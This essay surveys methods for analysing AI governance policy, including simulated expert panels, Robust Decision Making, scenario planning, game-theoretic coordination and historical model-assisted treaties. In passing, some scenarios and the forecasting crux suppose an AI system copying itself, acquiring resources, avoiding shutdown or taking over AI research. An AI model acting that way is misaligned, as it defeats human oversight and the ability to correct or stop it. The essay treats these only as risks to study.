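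One disagreement came from an ambiguous question. The briefing said that 30 per cent of ransomware victims pay, and that the payment is $550,000 when they do. When asked about the size of the payment, most simulated experts started from the average over all victims, $165,000, instead of the $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the written explanations, then clarified the question and ran the panel again. GPT-5.1's new estimates were within 6 per cent of the human median. Reconvening a human panel to fix one question would rarely be worth the expense.

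The roles added little diversity. After the experts had read each other's reasoning, different roles played by the same model differed by 0.5 percentage points on average, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.4 points. Five roles played by one model are therefore a poor substitute for five independent experts. This is a reason to doubt that Barnett and colleagues' rating prompt, which asks o3-mini to act as five judges, from a venture capitalist to a concerned citizen, produces varied ratings.

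These tests support using simulated panels for well-defined risk estimates, but Lorenz and Fritz didn't test whether the panels can judge if a law is affordable or would survive in court. An analyst could use a simulated panel to draft cost scores for a long list of measures, then ask human experts to check the scores that determine which package ranks first.

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) let simulated panels choose a strategy. In their demonstration on Germany's energy transition, one language model plays the experts who build the scenarios, then plays ten stakeholders, including industry, labour unions and environmental groups, who select a pathway to 2050. Anyone can trace how the panel reached each decision in the transcripts, which contain more than 250,000 words. But Ross and Ross don't compare the panel with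 real stakeholders, so the transcripts are no evidence that real unions or companies would accept the result.

The ranking step also removes much of the disagreement that the ten roles were meant to represent. The panel agrees on one score for each pathway on each criterion, such as feasibility or fairness. Each stakeholder has its own weights for the criteria, and the system averages the ten weighted totals. Since all ten use the same scores, this gives the same ranking as averaging the weights first. If industry puts 80 per cent of its weight on speed and 20 on public acceptance, and civil society does the reverse, the two together count as one stakeholder who weights both equally. Ross and Ross record each stakeholder's weights, so an analyst could instead rank the pathways for each stakeholder separately and look for one that none of them ranks near the bottom.

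## Testing strategies across many futures

Barnett and colleagues used a genetic search to find policy packages that score well under one set of assumptions. In Robust Decision Making (RDM), the analyst instead starts with a strategy and looks for the assumptions that would make it fail. The method comes from RAND, where Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, first applied it in full to a long-term policy problem. It aims to use computers to improve decisions without having to improve predictions (Lempert, 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*).

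### Finding the conditions for failure

An analyst begins by sorting the problem into four parts, known by the initials XLRM. For a law that requires developers to certify AI systems before deploying them, the parts might look like this:

| Part | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous uncertainties (X) | Things the decision-makers can't control | How fast AI abilities grow, how often tests miss a dangerous system |
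| Levers (L) | Actions they could take | Which systems need a certificate, who inspects them, how large the fines are |
| Relationships (R) | How uncertainties and levers lead to results | How developers respond to fines, how a missed fault leads to an accident |
| Measures (M) | Standards for judging the results | Deaths, economic losses, delays to useful products |

Each combination of uncertainties and relationships is one future. Six uncertainties with ten possible values each give a million futures, so the computer usually runs a sample. Testing ten strategies in 10,000 futures takes 100,000 runs, each scored on every measure.

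The program that produces these runs can look just like a forecasting model, but Lempert and colleagues judge it by how wide a range of plausible futures it generates. They advise including doubtful futures, because if one turns out to affect the choice of strategy, the analyst can examine it then and remove it if it is impossible. Varying the relationships is harder than varying the numbers, because it may require rewriting part of the program.

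The analyst then calculates each strategy's regret in each future, which is how far it falls short of the best strategy in that future. Lempert and colleagues do this separately for each measure, so that people with different values can see how well a strategy does on the measures they care about. They sometimes divide the regret by the best strategy's score, since falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million.

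Suppose that certification fails in 1,500 of 10,000 futures, meaning that its losses exceed an agreed limit. A minister can't do much with a list of 1,500 failures. Scenario discovery is the search for a short description that fits most of them, often using the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM).

PRIM starts with all 10,000 futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one end of one variable's range, such as the 5 per cent of futures in which industry has the least influence over inspectors. Each time, it compares the possible slices for every variable and removes the one that leaves the highest proportion of failures among the remaining futures. The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut does little harm.

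An analyst might find that certification tends to fail when industry pays most of the inspectors and AI abilities double in less than eight months. If 1,200 futures meet both conditions and certification fails in 960 of them, the description has a density of 80 per cent (960 ÷ 1,200) and a coverage of 64 per cent (960 of all 1,500 failures). Narrowing the conditions further might leave 700 futures with 665 failures, which would raise the density to 95 per cent but lower the coverage to 44 per cent. The analyst therefore has to choose between a description that is nearly always right and one that accounts for more of the failures.

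These figures depend on which futures the analyst chose to include, so they are not probabilities. Certification failed in 15 per cent of the runs, but including twice as many futures with fast progress could raise that figure even though nothing in the world had changed.

Next, the analyst revises the strategy. If certification fails when industry pays the inspectors, the government could pay them from a levy instead. The analyst tests the new version in the same futures, and it may fail in different ones, such as those where a public agency can't hire enough experts. The analyst keeps revising and testing until the remaining failures are too rare or too expensive to guard against. Lempert and colleagues find probabilities most useful at this late stage, when only a few uncertainties still matter. The analyst can then ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for a different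 strategy to be better.

### How sixteen fixed strategies failed

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on how the world economy could grow through the twenty-first century without ruining the environment. They considered policies to speed up decoupling, which means reducing the pollution per unit of economic output. They began with 16 fixed strategies, each raising the rate of decoupling by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in rich countries and by one of the same four amounts in poor ones.

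Across a grid of 121 futures with different rates of growth and decoupling, a modest strategy that added one point everywhere had little regret in almost every case when the measure was human development in rich countries. On a worldwide measure that included the environment, it did badly wherever growth outpaced decoupling. A crash programme did well in those futures but was an overreaction where the problem would largely have gone away without it. A computer search then found that each of the 16 strategies failed across a wide range of futures on at least one measure.

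On the study's maps, regret counts as "overwhelming" once a strategy scores more than 2 per cent below the best one available. This is a strict standard for failure, and some of the fixed strategies might have passed a looser one.

The most robust strategy set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policies every year to reach them, within limits on cost. Lempert and colleagues then asked RAND experts, standing in for the sides in the real debate, to think of surprises that would break with current trends, and tested the strategy against those too. They present this work as a demonstration of the method and make no recommendations about the environment.

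Planners have since used RDM on more practical problems. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes how RDM is used in water planning, where the recent climate no longer reliably predicts future supplies. RDM is harder to apply to AI, because people understand much less about how governments and AI companies will react to one another than about how a reservoir fills and empties.

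### Three policies and a fourth future

A small example shows how the choice among strategies works once the runs are finished. These invented figures are losses out of 100, so lower is better:

| Policy | AI danger is low | AI danger is high | AI danger is moderate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 5 | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Certification | 20 | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Strict limits | 60 | 15 | 30 | 55 |

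The columns represent three worldviews. If danger is high, strict limits are the best policy, with a loss of 15. Certification has a loss of 40 in that column, 25 more than strict limits, so its regret is 25, its largest in any column. Light rules have a regret of 65 in the same column, and strict limits have a regret of 55 when danger is low. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, so it picks certification, even though certification is not the best policy under any of the three worldviews.

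People who are confident in one worldview have no reason to accept that result. Someone who is sure that danger is low prefers light rules, and someone who is sure that it is high prefers strict limits. If a person divides the remaining probability equally between the other two worldviews, light rules have a lower expected loss than certification once the probability of low danger exceeds about 65 per cent, and strict limits do once the probability of high danger exceeds about 41 per cent. Certification is therefore a compromise for people who are unsure, or for a group whose members are confident in different worldviews.

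Now suppose the analysis includes a fourth future, in which industry captures the certification scheme and dangerous systems get certificates that people trust. Light rules lose 60 there, certification loses 95 and strict limits lose 35, so certification's regret is 60. The largest regrets across all four futures become 65 for light rules, 60 for certification and 55 for strict limits, so the recommendation is now strict limits. As in the earlier licensing example, the recommendation changed only because the list of futures changed.

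Minimax regret is only one of the rules an analyst could use:

| Rule | Choice with three futures | Choice with four futures |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest largest regret | Certification (25) | Strict limits (55) |
| Smallest worst-case loss | Certification (40) | Strict limits (60) |
| Smallest average loss, with all futures equally likely | Certification (31.7) | Strict limits (35) |
| Loss of 50 or less in the most futures | Certification (3 of 3) | Certification and strict limits tie (3 of 4) |

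Here, adding one future matters more than switching rules. But the rules handle unlikely futures very differently. Under expected loss, certification is still the better choice as long as the chance of capture is below about 5 per cent, assuming the other three worldviews share the rest of the probability equally. Minimax regret does not depend on that chance, so strict limits would be the better choice under that rule even if capture had a one-in-a-million chance.

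This makes the result easy to influence. If the estimated loss from captured certification were 89 instead of 95, certification's largest regret would be 54 and it would win again. A lobbyist for strict limits would only have to exaggerate the loss by a few points. Lempert and colleagues list several such faults, most of which the statistician L. J. Savage described in 1950. Participants can manipulate the rule by misstating their views, and a view counts just as much when one person holds it as when a thousand do.

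The ranking can also depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose an international inspectorate loses 70 in each of the first three futures but only 20 in the fourth, where industry captures the national scheme. Its largest regret is 65, so it doesn't win. But its low loss in the fourth future raises certification's regret there to 75, which moves certification from second place to last, behind light rules.

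Choosing by the worst case avoids that problem, since it depends only on each policy's own losses. However, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* warns that this rule is often too conservative. It can also let a future that is bad under every policy determine the choice. Suppose that in a fifth future disaster is almost certain, with losses of 96 under light rules, 97 under certification and 98 under strict limits. The worst-case rule now selects light rules, because their loss is one point lower than certification's in a future that no policy can do much about. Under minimax regret, that future has little effect, because the losses in it differ by at most two points.

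Meeting a threshold is the easiest rule to explain to a committee, though the committee still has to agree on the threshold. The rule resembles what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or looking for an option that is good enough. Certification is the only policy with a loss of 50 or less in all three of the original worldviews. If the threshold were 30, strict limits would meet it in two worldviews and the other policies in only one each.

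Analysts can use different rules for different uncertainties. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* averages over uncertain numbers within each climate model, then applies minimax regret across models with different structures. The same approach would suit AI worldviews. Each group could calculate a policy's expected loss from its own probabilities, and the analyst would compare regrets across the groups without deciding which group was right. Each loss in the example could be one of these expected losses.

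### Plans that change course

The environmental study found that a strategy did better when it could respond to events. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* describes a method, developed by James Dewar and others at RAND, in which planners prepare for such responses from the start. They identify the assumptions their strategy depends on. They then prepare shaping actions to make good futures more likely and hedging actions to limit the damage from bad ones, and they choose signposts that indicate when to change the mix of actions.

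For the certification law, a shaping action might be to pay for research into better tests. A hedging action might be to draft a law imposing strict limits and keep it ready. The signpost could be an annual audit in which independent experts re-examine a sample of certified systems, with the strict law taking effect if they find more than a set number of dangerous ones. Suppose that the audits cost 2 points of loss in every worldview:

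| Policy | Low danger | High danger | Moderate danger | Captured certification | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits from the start | 60 | 15 | 30 | 35 | 55 |
| Certification with an audit that works | 22 | 42 | 37 | 45 | 27 |
| The audit detects capture too late | 22 | 42 | 37 | 92 | 57 |
| The audit raises a false alarm when danger is low | 58 | 42 | 37 | 45 | 53 |

If the audit works, the adaptive plan's largest regret is about half that of strict limits. A false alarm when danger is low removes nearly all of that advantage, and if the audit detects capture too late, the plan's largest regret is slightly higher than that of strict limits. Because the plan's performance depends on its signpost, an analyst should test the signpost as well as the policy across many futures, and include the time the warning takes to arrive among the model's uncertainties.

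Governments also need time to act on a warning. Suppose a government wants strict limits in force before developers train systems above a certain size, and the largest training runs double in size every six months. If passing the law takes 18 months, training runs will grow eightfold in that time, so the signpost has to be set at one-eighth of the size limit. If a draft is ready and parliament can pass it in six months, the signpost can be set at half the limit. Preparation costs money, but it lets a government wait for better evidence.

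One of Drescher's main doubts about his own proposal for modelling AI governance concerns the trade-off between early warnings and expensive preparations. A signpost needs to detect real problems early enough to leave time for a response, without raising too many false alarms. Where companies and governments have reason to keep their progress secret, it may trigger only when action is already necessary. Planners would then have to prepare for many situations, most of which will never happen.

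Companies may also manipulate the signpost. If strict limits start after a certain number of reported accidents, every developer has a reason to report fewer. An outside audit is harder to manipulate, but the companies that captured the certification scheme might try to capture the audit too.

Flexibility has other drawbacks. Lempert and colleagues point out that decision-makers sometimes claim to be keeping their options open when they are putting off a hard choice. An inflexible position can also win concessions, as in the game of chicken, where a driver who clearly can't swerve forces the other driver to swerve. In a race between two countries, a treaty commitment that is hard to reverse may do more to restrain a rival than a plan with an exit clause.

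### The case for trying this on AI

RDM suits problems in which people disagree about the probabilities, many factors interact, and several policies are available. AI governance meets all three conditions. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) doesn't use simulation but reaches a related conclusion, that sound public governance can't depend on a single forecast of AI progress up to 2030. It recommends controls that apply under set conditions and that governments revise as they learn more.

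Drescher explains the appeal with the board game Othello. Planning for the most likely future is like asking experts to predict an opponent's entire sequence of moves and planning around that prediction. The plan becomes useless at the first unexpected move. A player could instead test a general strategy, such as keeping as many moves available as possible, on billions of simulated games. If the strategy fails in the simulated endgames, the player can still start with it and prepare a different one for the end.

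The analogy makes the task look easier than it is. A computer can simulate Othello perfectly because everyone knows the rules, but people disagree about how governments and AI companies respond to events. In Drescher's own example of a bad surprise, people in his circles were debating around 2016 whether anyone could keep a dangerous AI system safely confined when they learned about OpenAI, a company that he thought didn't intend to try. A simulation would have prepared them only if somebody had thought to include such a company.

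Drescher suggests two ways to put the idea into practice. The cheaper one is a free, open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures. Its developer would update it about once a year, and think tanks would copy it, add their own assumptions and look for conditions in which their policies fail. The other is a consultancy whose staff would adapt the model for each client and set up dashboards to watch for signposts. He considers the consultancy more promising, because many think tanks have nobody who could adapt the software and because the staff would learn what their clients need. A new think tank built around the method would be a last resort, since it would duplicate the work of existing ones.

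He expects working out a response in advance to help most when a chance to pass legislation appears suddenly and doesn't last. An organisation that starts its analysis after the chance appears will probably miss it. When the opportunity is predictable and long, waiting and reacting is more efficient.

Drescher gives the project five stars, apparently out of five, for both tractability and neglectedness, but only two for its chances of overcoming outside obstacles. Think tanks may not have time to refine their strategies this way, or may be hard to interest. He also thinks it plausible that they could manage without the method. If many think tanks make different plans, a few will happen to have prepared for whatever occurs and can cover for the rest while they recover. A shared model might weaken this protection if it led all of them to overlook the same thing.

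### Has anyone done it?

Drescher said he knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and that still seems true of the full method, which combines a simulation, thousands of futures and a systematic search for failures. But several groups have used their own judgement to test AI policies against a handful of futures.

The closest example in public policy is *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG. CFG started with more than forty policy options for Europe and five scenarios: AI progress levels off, a few companies dominate, the United States and China race, governments cooperate after a scare, or AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates. Evaluators rated each option for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also rated their confidence in each option and voted for their top ten. CFG kept twenty options, including hiring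 AI experts into government at close to industry pay and funding basic safety research.

One of the twenty is a unified European capital market. CFG considers this critical if a few companies dominate or a race develops, and useful but less urgent if progress levels off. More investment helps in almost any future, so a robustness test favours it. The same test disfavours measures that are vital in one future and useless in the rest, and CFG says it gave such measures lower priority. An adaptive plan could hold them in reserve until a signpost shows they are needed.

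CFG also warns that the twenty options form a system, and that adopting only some could leave Europe with fragmented capabilities. But the evaluators rated each option separately. Parliaments rarely adopt twenty measures together, so an RDM study of the same portfolio would probably treat the share of options that becomes law as one of its main uncertainties.

In a second example, *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) compared 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia with 15 scenarios, which gave 75 cases. The scenarios covered five kinds of activity, each with three increasing levels of AI independence. In one activity, for example, the AI system first helps a student with a draft, then produces an assignment under the student's direction, and finally completes a semester's work alone.

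| What the AI system does | Cases with a clear way to decide |
|---|---|
| Assists a person | 16 of 25 |
| Carries out a task that a person delegates | 4 of 25 |
| Acts on its own | 0 of 25 |

In 50 of the 55 unclear cases, the documents named someone responsible but didn't adequately explain how that person should decide. Scenario discovery aims for findings like this, which show both when the rules fail and what to repair. Poudyal did all the coding alone. The study covered only published documents, so the universities might handle these cases better or worse than their documents suggest.

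The British government has published five AI scenarios for others to use in testing policies. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, departments should ask how they would meet their objectives in each one.

### A few scenarios, or one in detail

These exercises are forms of scenario planning, in which people compare strategies across a small number of contrasting futures. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. It can show which forecasts matter. For example, if a strategy works when AI develops slowly but fails when it develops fast, the speed of development is worth trying to predict.

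The number of combinations grows quickly as variables are added. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for working through them by hand at about four to six variables. It cites Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law, with five variables that give 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield mostly examined one variable at a time, which can miss interactions. For example, slow progress may be safer if alignment is hard, but if alignment is easy, people might prefer to have the benefits sooner.

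Another study, by Kilian and colleagues, uses 14 variables that can be combined in 15,116,544 ways. They surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the combinations to four scenarios that represent clusters of expert opinion. Four scenarios are manageable, but the reduction removes the futures that experts didn't expect, which are the most important ones to include in a robustness test. At one second per combination, a computer could run all 15 million in about 175 days, and a hundred computers could do it in less than two days.

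The environmental study shows how a small set of scenarios can mislead. Lempert and colleagues recreated three well-known scenarios from another research group, one of which described a slide into poverty and environmental collapse. The modest strategy, with one extra point of decoupling everywhere, performed well in all three on every measure, so a planner with only those scenarios would have called it robust. But the three lie close together on the map of 121 futures, and a small change to the assumptions behind the worst one made the strategy fail.

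AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing out one future in detail rather than testing many. The group, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, challenges anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company is acting in its own interest. If nobody can write such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

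One example is a law that makes developers liable for harm. In a future like *AI 2027*, a US company is using a possibly misaligned system to speed up its research, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company risks disaster if it continues and loses its lead if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit has little effect on that choice, although the law may have prevented some dangerous product releases earlier. Supporters of liability can reply that the law targets other dangers, and supporters and critics can then argue about which future is more likely.

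The method also exposed a gap in the group's own plans. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, they noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They then added an emergency programme to develop it. A simulation wouldn't have revealed this gap unless its designers had already included verification technology as a variable.

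AI Futures Project acknowledges that a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, and that readers may argue over details that don't matter. A story also follows a single path, so a policy that succeeds in it may fail in a slightly different one. The group therefore writes several scenarios and treats a good story as a minimum requirement for a policy. A reader of the post objected to the assumption that governments follow their interests, since leaders can act on pride or impulse. A simulation can address this more easily than a story by including runs in which a leader behaves unpredictably.

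Detailed stories and large simulations reveal different faults in a policy, and an analyst with enough time should use both. Writing two or three stories first is an easy way to find out which variables to include in the model. The analyst can then vary them together in the simulation and look for clusters of failures. A story about a typical future from the worst cluster would show a minister how the policy fails, and might reveal another variable missing from the model.

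## Whether shared models reduce coordination failures

A strategy can hold up in every simulated future and still fail because the governments and companies that would have to carry it out don't act together. Meyer's main case for AMTAIR is that shared models would help them do so. The argument runs through the thesis's introduction, *The Coordination Crisis in AI Governance*, and its conclusion, *Toward Coordinated AI Governance*. It has three premises:

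1. Work on AI risk is fragmented.
2. A main cause is that people lack a shared way to represent their beliefs.
3. Formal models supply one.

From these Meyer infers that formal models would improve coordination.

Fragmentation is real but isn't always a fault. Meyer lists three pairs of organisations as examples of duplicated effort, and rates the duplication as high between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's programme on embedded agency, which studies how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, and the programme on comprehensive AI services at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Whether advanced AI will be such an agent or a collection of specialised services is one of the disputed questions on Cottier and Shah's 2019 map, so the two institutes were pursuing different answers rather than duplicating work. A better example from Meyer is researchers solving a safety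 problem under assumptions that a later policy makes false.

By the end of the thesis, Meyer partly withdraws the claim about causes. Meyer says the project began from the idea that experts were talking past one another and that translation tools would fix this, but concludes that disagreements about values, priorities and acceptable risks would remain even if communication were perfect. Truong and colleagues studied podcast arguments and found that about one disagreement in six was rooted in a dispute over definitions, which gives a rough sense of how much translation could help.

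Two people can use the same boxes and arrows to draw incompatible diagrams, so sharing a notation doesn't mean sharing a model. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers resisted his structure, and nearly everyone can accept the tree built by Herrington's team largely because it leaves out what they disagree about.

Meyer lists measuring coordination improvements as future research and relies on inference from comparisons, such as the claim that shared frameworks helped the world survive the nuclear age. Meyer's examples of these frameworks are deterrence theory, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and hotlines and treaties. Only deterrence theory resembles a shared model. The agency sends inspectors, and a hotline lets leaders talk during a crisis.

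### Beliefs, distrust and interests

Suppose two companies could each finish their safety tests or release a system early, and both release early. This could happen for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies:

| Cause | What is going on | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Differing beliefs | One company thinks its system is safe and sees no reason to wait | Evidence about the danger |
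| Distrust | Both want to wait, but each expects the other to release | A believable promise, or inspections |
| Conflicting interests | Each would release even if it were certain that the other would wait | Penalties, payments or a different bargain |

Meyer says that AI development resembles a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, as if it made little difference which. For the value of a shared model, it makes a great deal of difference. A stag hunt is a game about distrust: hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. A prisoner's dilemma is a game about conflicting interests. These are one company's payoffs in each:

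| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 4 | 3 |
| It releases and the other waits | 3 | 5 |
| Both release | 2 | 1 |
| It waits and the other releases | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the other company waits. In the stag hunt, waiting is worth 4p on average and releasing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Waiting is better when

4p > 2 + p, so p > 2/3.

A company that puts p, the probability that the other company waits, at 50 per cent will release, because its expected payoff is 2.5 from releasing and 2 from waiting. At 80 per cent it will wait, because the expected payoff is then 3.2 from waiting and 2.8 from releasing. A shared model could raise a company's estimate of p. If both companies publicly adopt a model in which early release is dangerous, each has a reason to expect the other to wait.

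The margin is thin, though, because each company must guess what the other expects. Suppose each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other has accepted the model. If every company that accepts it waits, the probability p that the other waits is 0.8, and both cooperate. But if a company that accepts the model has a 20 per cent chance of releasing anyway, p falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, just below the two-thirds needed for cooperation, and both release. Briefing each company privately would therefore help less than a public commitment.

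In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other company waits with probability p, waiting is worth 3p and releasing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Releasing is better by 1 + p, whatever p is. Reassurance that the other company will wait increases the incentive to release, because the gain from releasing rises from 1 when the other company is sure to release to 2 when it is sure to wait.

A model can still help if it changes what the companies think the payoffs are, as a higher cost of racing did in the game between two countries. Suppose both companies conclude from the model that any early release would lower each company's payoff by 3 because of expected losses from accidents. The four payoffs become 3, 2, −2 and −3, which makes the game a stag hunt, and waiting has the higher expected payoff when p is above one half. But if they concluded from a model that the danger was small, the game would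 become a prisoner's dilemma again. More information does not always make the outcome safer, as the race between AI teams that learn one another's capabilities showed.

### California's oil platforms

MTAIR's modellers cite as evidence a long impasse among 22 organisations over what to do with old oil platforms off southern California. They say that after a model refocused the discussion on specific assumptions, 20 of the organisations agreed on a plan, which the state legislature made law almost unanimously.

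The leases for the 27 offshore oil and gas platforms required the owners to remove them completely. The alternative, known as rigs-to-reefs, was to cut each structure off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as an artificial reef. In *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms*, Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy (2015) describe PLATFORM, a model they helped build for a study the state requested. Each option gets a score from 0 to 100 on each of eight attributes, such as cost, fish production, air quality and strict compliance with the leases. Users weight the attributes, and the program adds up the weighted scores.

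With the default weights, partial removal of the largest platform, Harmony, scored 14.8 points higher than complete removal. Only changing the weight on strict compliance could reverse that result on its own. As that weight rose from 0 to 100, the number of platforms for which complete removal was the better option rose from none to all 27. Uncertainty about the cost of removal mattered much less. The disagreement was therefore mainly about whether oil companies should have to keep their word, a value judgement that further study of the seabed could not settle.

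The plan also included a payment to the state. Complete removal would cost about $1.09 billion, partial removal would save roughly half of that, and the state would receive at least 55 per cent of the savings, mostly for ocean conservation. *Rigs to reefs a win-win for stakeholders* (Henrion, 2015) describes this as a way to make partial removal more attractive to environmental advocates. The agreement therefore depended partly on changing the payoffs, though the model helped by showing how much money there was to share.

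The order of events seems to weaken the claim that the model produced the agreement. LegiScan's *CA AB2503* (2010) lists the votes, and Legal Planet's *California Ocean Science Trust Releases Study Evaluating Alternatives for Decommissioning California’s Offshore* (2010) gives the study's release date.

| 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 February | A member of the Assembly introduces the bill |
| 2 June | The Assembly passes it, 73–0 |
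| The week before 14 June | The Ocean Science Trust releases the study |
| 25 August | The Senate passes an amended version, 31–1 |
| 31 August | The Assembly accepts the amendments, 68–2 |
| 30 September | The governor signs it |

The legislature's most lopsided vote came before the study was public. Hecht (2010), an environmental lawyer at UCLA who was on the study's advisory board but not its modelling team, concluded that the report "could not meaningfully inform the lawmaking process". The study's backers had meant it to start a long policy discussion, but the legislature moved faster. Supporters of the bill then cited the findings, while opponents criticised the methods.

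The Ocean Science Trust, which managed the study, says legislators changed the bill to reflect some of the major findings. This fits the dates, since the Senate amended the bill several times over the summer. The modellers had also shown interim results to the advisory committee, so some of the findings may have circulated earlier. The study could well have improved the details of a bill that was going to pass anyway.

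The bill had other advantages. Its author was the Speaker of the Assembly, and the Los Angeles Times' *Leaving old drilling-rig pieces in the ocean has big support in Legislature* connects the 73–0 vote with his political clout. The legislature had not been deadlocked either. According to Hecht, both houses had passed a similar bill in 2001, but the governor vetoed it because he saw no conclusive evidence that converted platforms helped marine life. That veto is the best argument for the study's importance, because it suggests that the earlier bill failed for lack of evidence. But even Oceana, a conservation group that supported the 2010 law, said there was still no evidence of a net ecological benefit compared with areas left in their natural state.

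The count of 20 out of 22 is hard to confirm from sources outside the modelling team. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 2503* (2010) lists two opponents, the Environmental Defense Center and Sierra Club California, which fits the number of dissenters, but it lists only seven supporters. Henrion and colleagues describe a "near consensus" with local environmental groups as the only active dissenters.

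Whatever its cause, the agreement had little effect on the platforms themselves. No oil company had applied to the programme by late 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Failures of California's first plan to stop offshore oil drilling cast shadow* (2021). A state senator who tried to reform the programme said that political compromise had made the permit process almost unworkable. Orange County Coastkeeper, which had supported the law, blames unrealistic deadlines and unresolved questions of liability. PLATFORM mainly compared complete with partial removal, but owners preferred to do neither, because continuing to pump, even at a loss, was cheaper than paying to remove a platform.

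There was little consensus about a later attempt to fix the programme. The Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *SB 588* (2018) lists nine supporters and at least 30 opponents, including Defenders of Wildlife and a federation of fishermen's associations. Many of the opponents had not taken a formal position in 2010, so the list doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. The federal government had also just announced plans for new offshore drilling, which gave environmental groups another reason to object to anything that made platforms cheaper to abandon.

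### Treaties negotiated with a model

Two older cases are more encouraging and suggest what conditions a model needs. Roger Fisher and William Ury describe one in their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. At the United Nations negotiations on the Law of the Sea in the 1970s, countries disagreed about what companies should pay to mine metals from the deep seabed. India, speaking for developing countries, proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, while the United States wanted no initial fee.

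Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a model of a seabed mine's economics, which both sides gradually came to accept as objective. It showed the Indian delegate that a company would have to pay the fee about five years before it earned anything, which would make mining almost impossible. At a 15 per cent discount rate, for example, $60 million paid five years early is equivalent to about $121 million when revenue begins. The model also showed the American delegates, who had relied mostly on figures from mining companies, that a mine could afford some initial fee. Both sides changed their positions without having to admit defeat.

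The two sides wanted different shares of the money, but both would get nothing if nobody mined. They also held false beliefs that a calculation could correct. They agreed on fees, but the United States still voted against the finished convention in 1982, mainly because of its rules on seabed mining, and a further agreement in 1994 set aside most of the detailed financial terms.

European countries used a model more extensively to reduce acid rain. In 1985 many of them promised to cut their sulphur emissions by the same 30 per cent, but Britain refused to join. For the next sulphur agreement, signed in Oslo in 1994, negotiators relied on RAINS, a model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which Eastern and Western countries had founded during the Cold War. RAINS traced sulphur from each country's chimneys to where it fell, compared the amount with what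 the soils and lakes there could absorb, and searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet a chosen target. The countries then accepted different limits, and this time Britain signed.

A plan that lowers the total cost can raise the cost for one country. Suppose two countries must together cut emissions by 60,000 tonnes, and removing a tonne costs $200 in one and $800 in the other. Equal cuts of 30,000 tonnes would cost them $6 million and $24 million. If the low-cost country makes the whole cut, the total falls from $30 million to $12 million, but its own bill doubles. A model can show the saving, but somebody still has to persuade the low-cost country to accept the larger bill, perhaps with a payment. In Oslo, several governments promised smaller cuts than the RAINS calculations had suggested.

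Other factors also contributed to the reduction in pollution, so it is difficult to say how much of it was due to the RAINS model. Governments supplied and checked the data about their own countries, and a network of measuring stations tracked pollution across borders, which made cheating hard to hide. Britain was already replacing coal with gas for commercial reasons, so its cuts were cheaper than they would have been ten years earlier.

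Negotiators working on AI would have few of these advantages. Nobody can measure the risk of losing control of an AI system the way a monitoring station measures sulphur. The seabed and acid-rain models were also used to answer narrow questions. A similarly narrow model for AI negotiations might estimate what an inspection scheme would cost, or how much computing power a country could hide from inspectors. Governments that disagree about the danger could still agree on those estimates.

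### When optimists and pessimists worked together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, provides the most direct evidence on AI. It reports the institute's 2023 attempt to bring two opposing groups closer together through adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

Half of the 22 participants were experts in AI-related fields who were worried about AI. The other half were sceptics, mainly superforecasters. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, debated them and made forecasts. They also looked for cruxes in the form of questions that would be resolved by 2030.

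| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the worried group became less worried. By the end, that group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. With 11 people on each side, a few people changing their minds could account for the whole shift, and the institute concluded that neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

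One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by about one point, so waiting for the evidence would not resolve their disagreement soon.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the worried group 40 per cent, to a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being. Much of their disagreement was about how soon and how suddenly AI could cause such harm.

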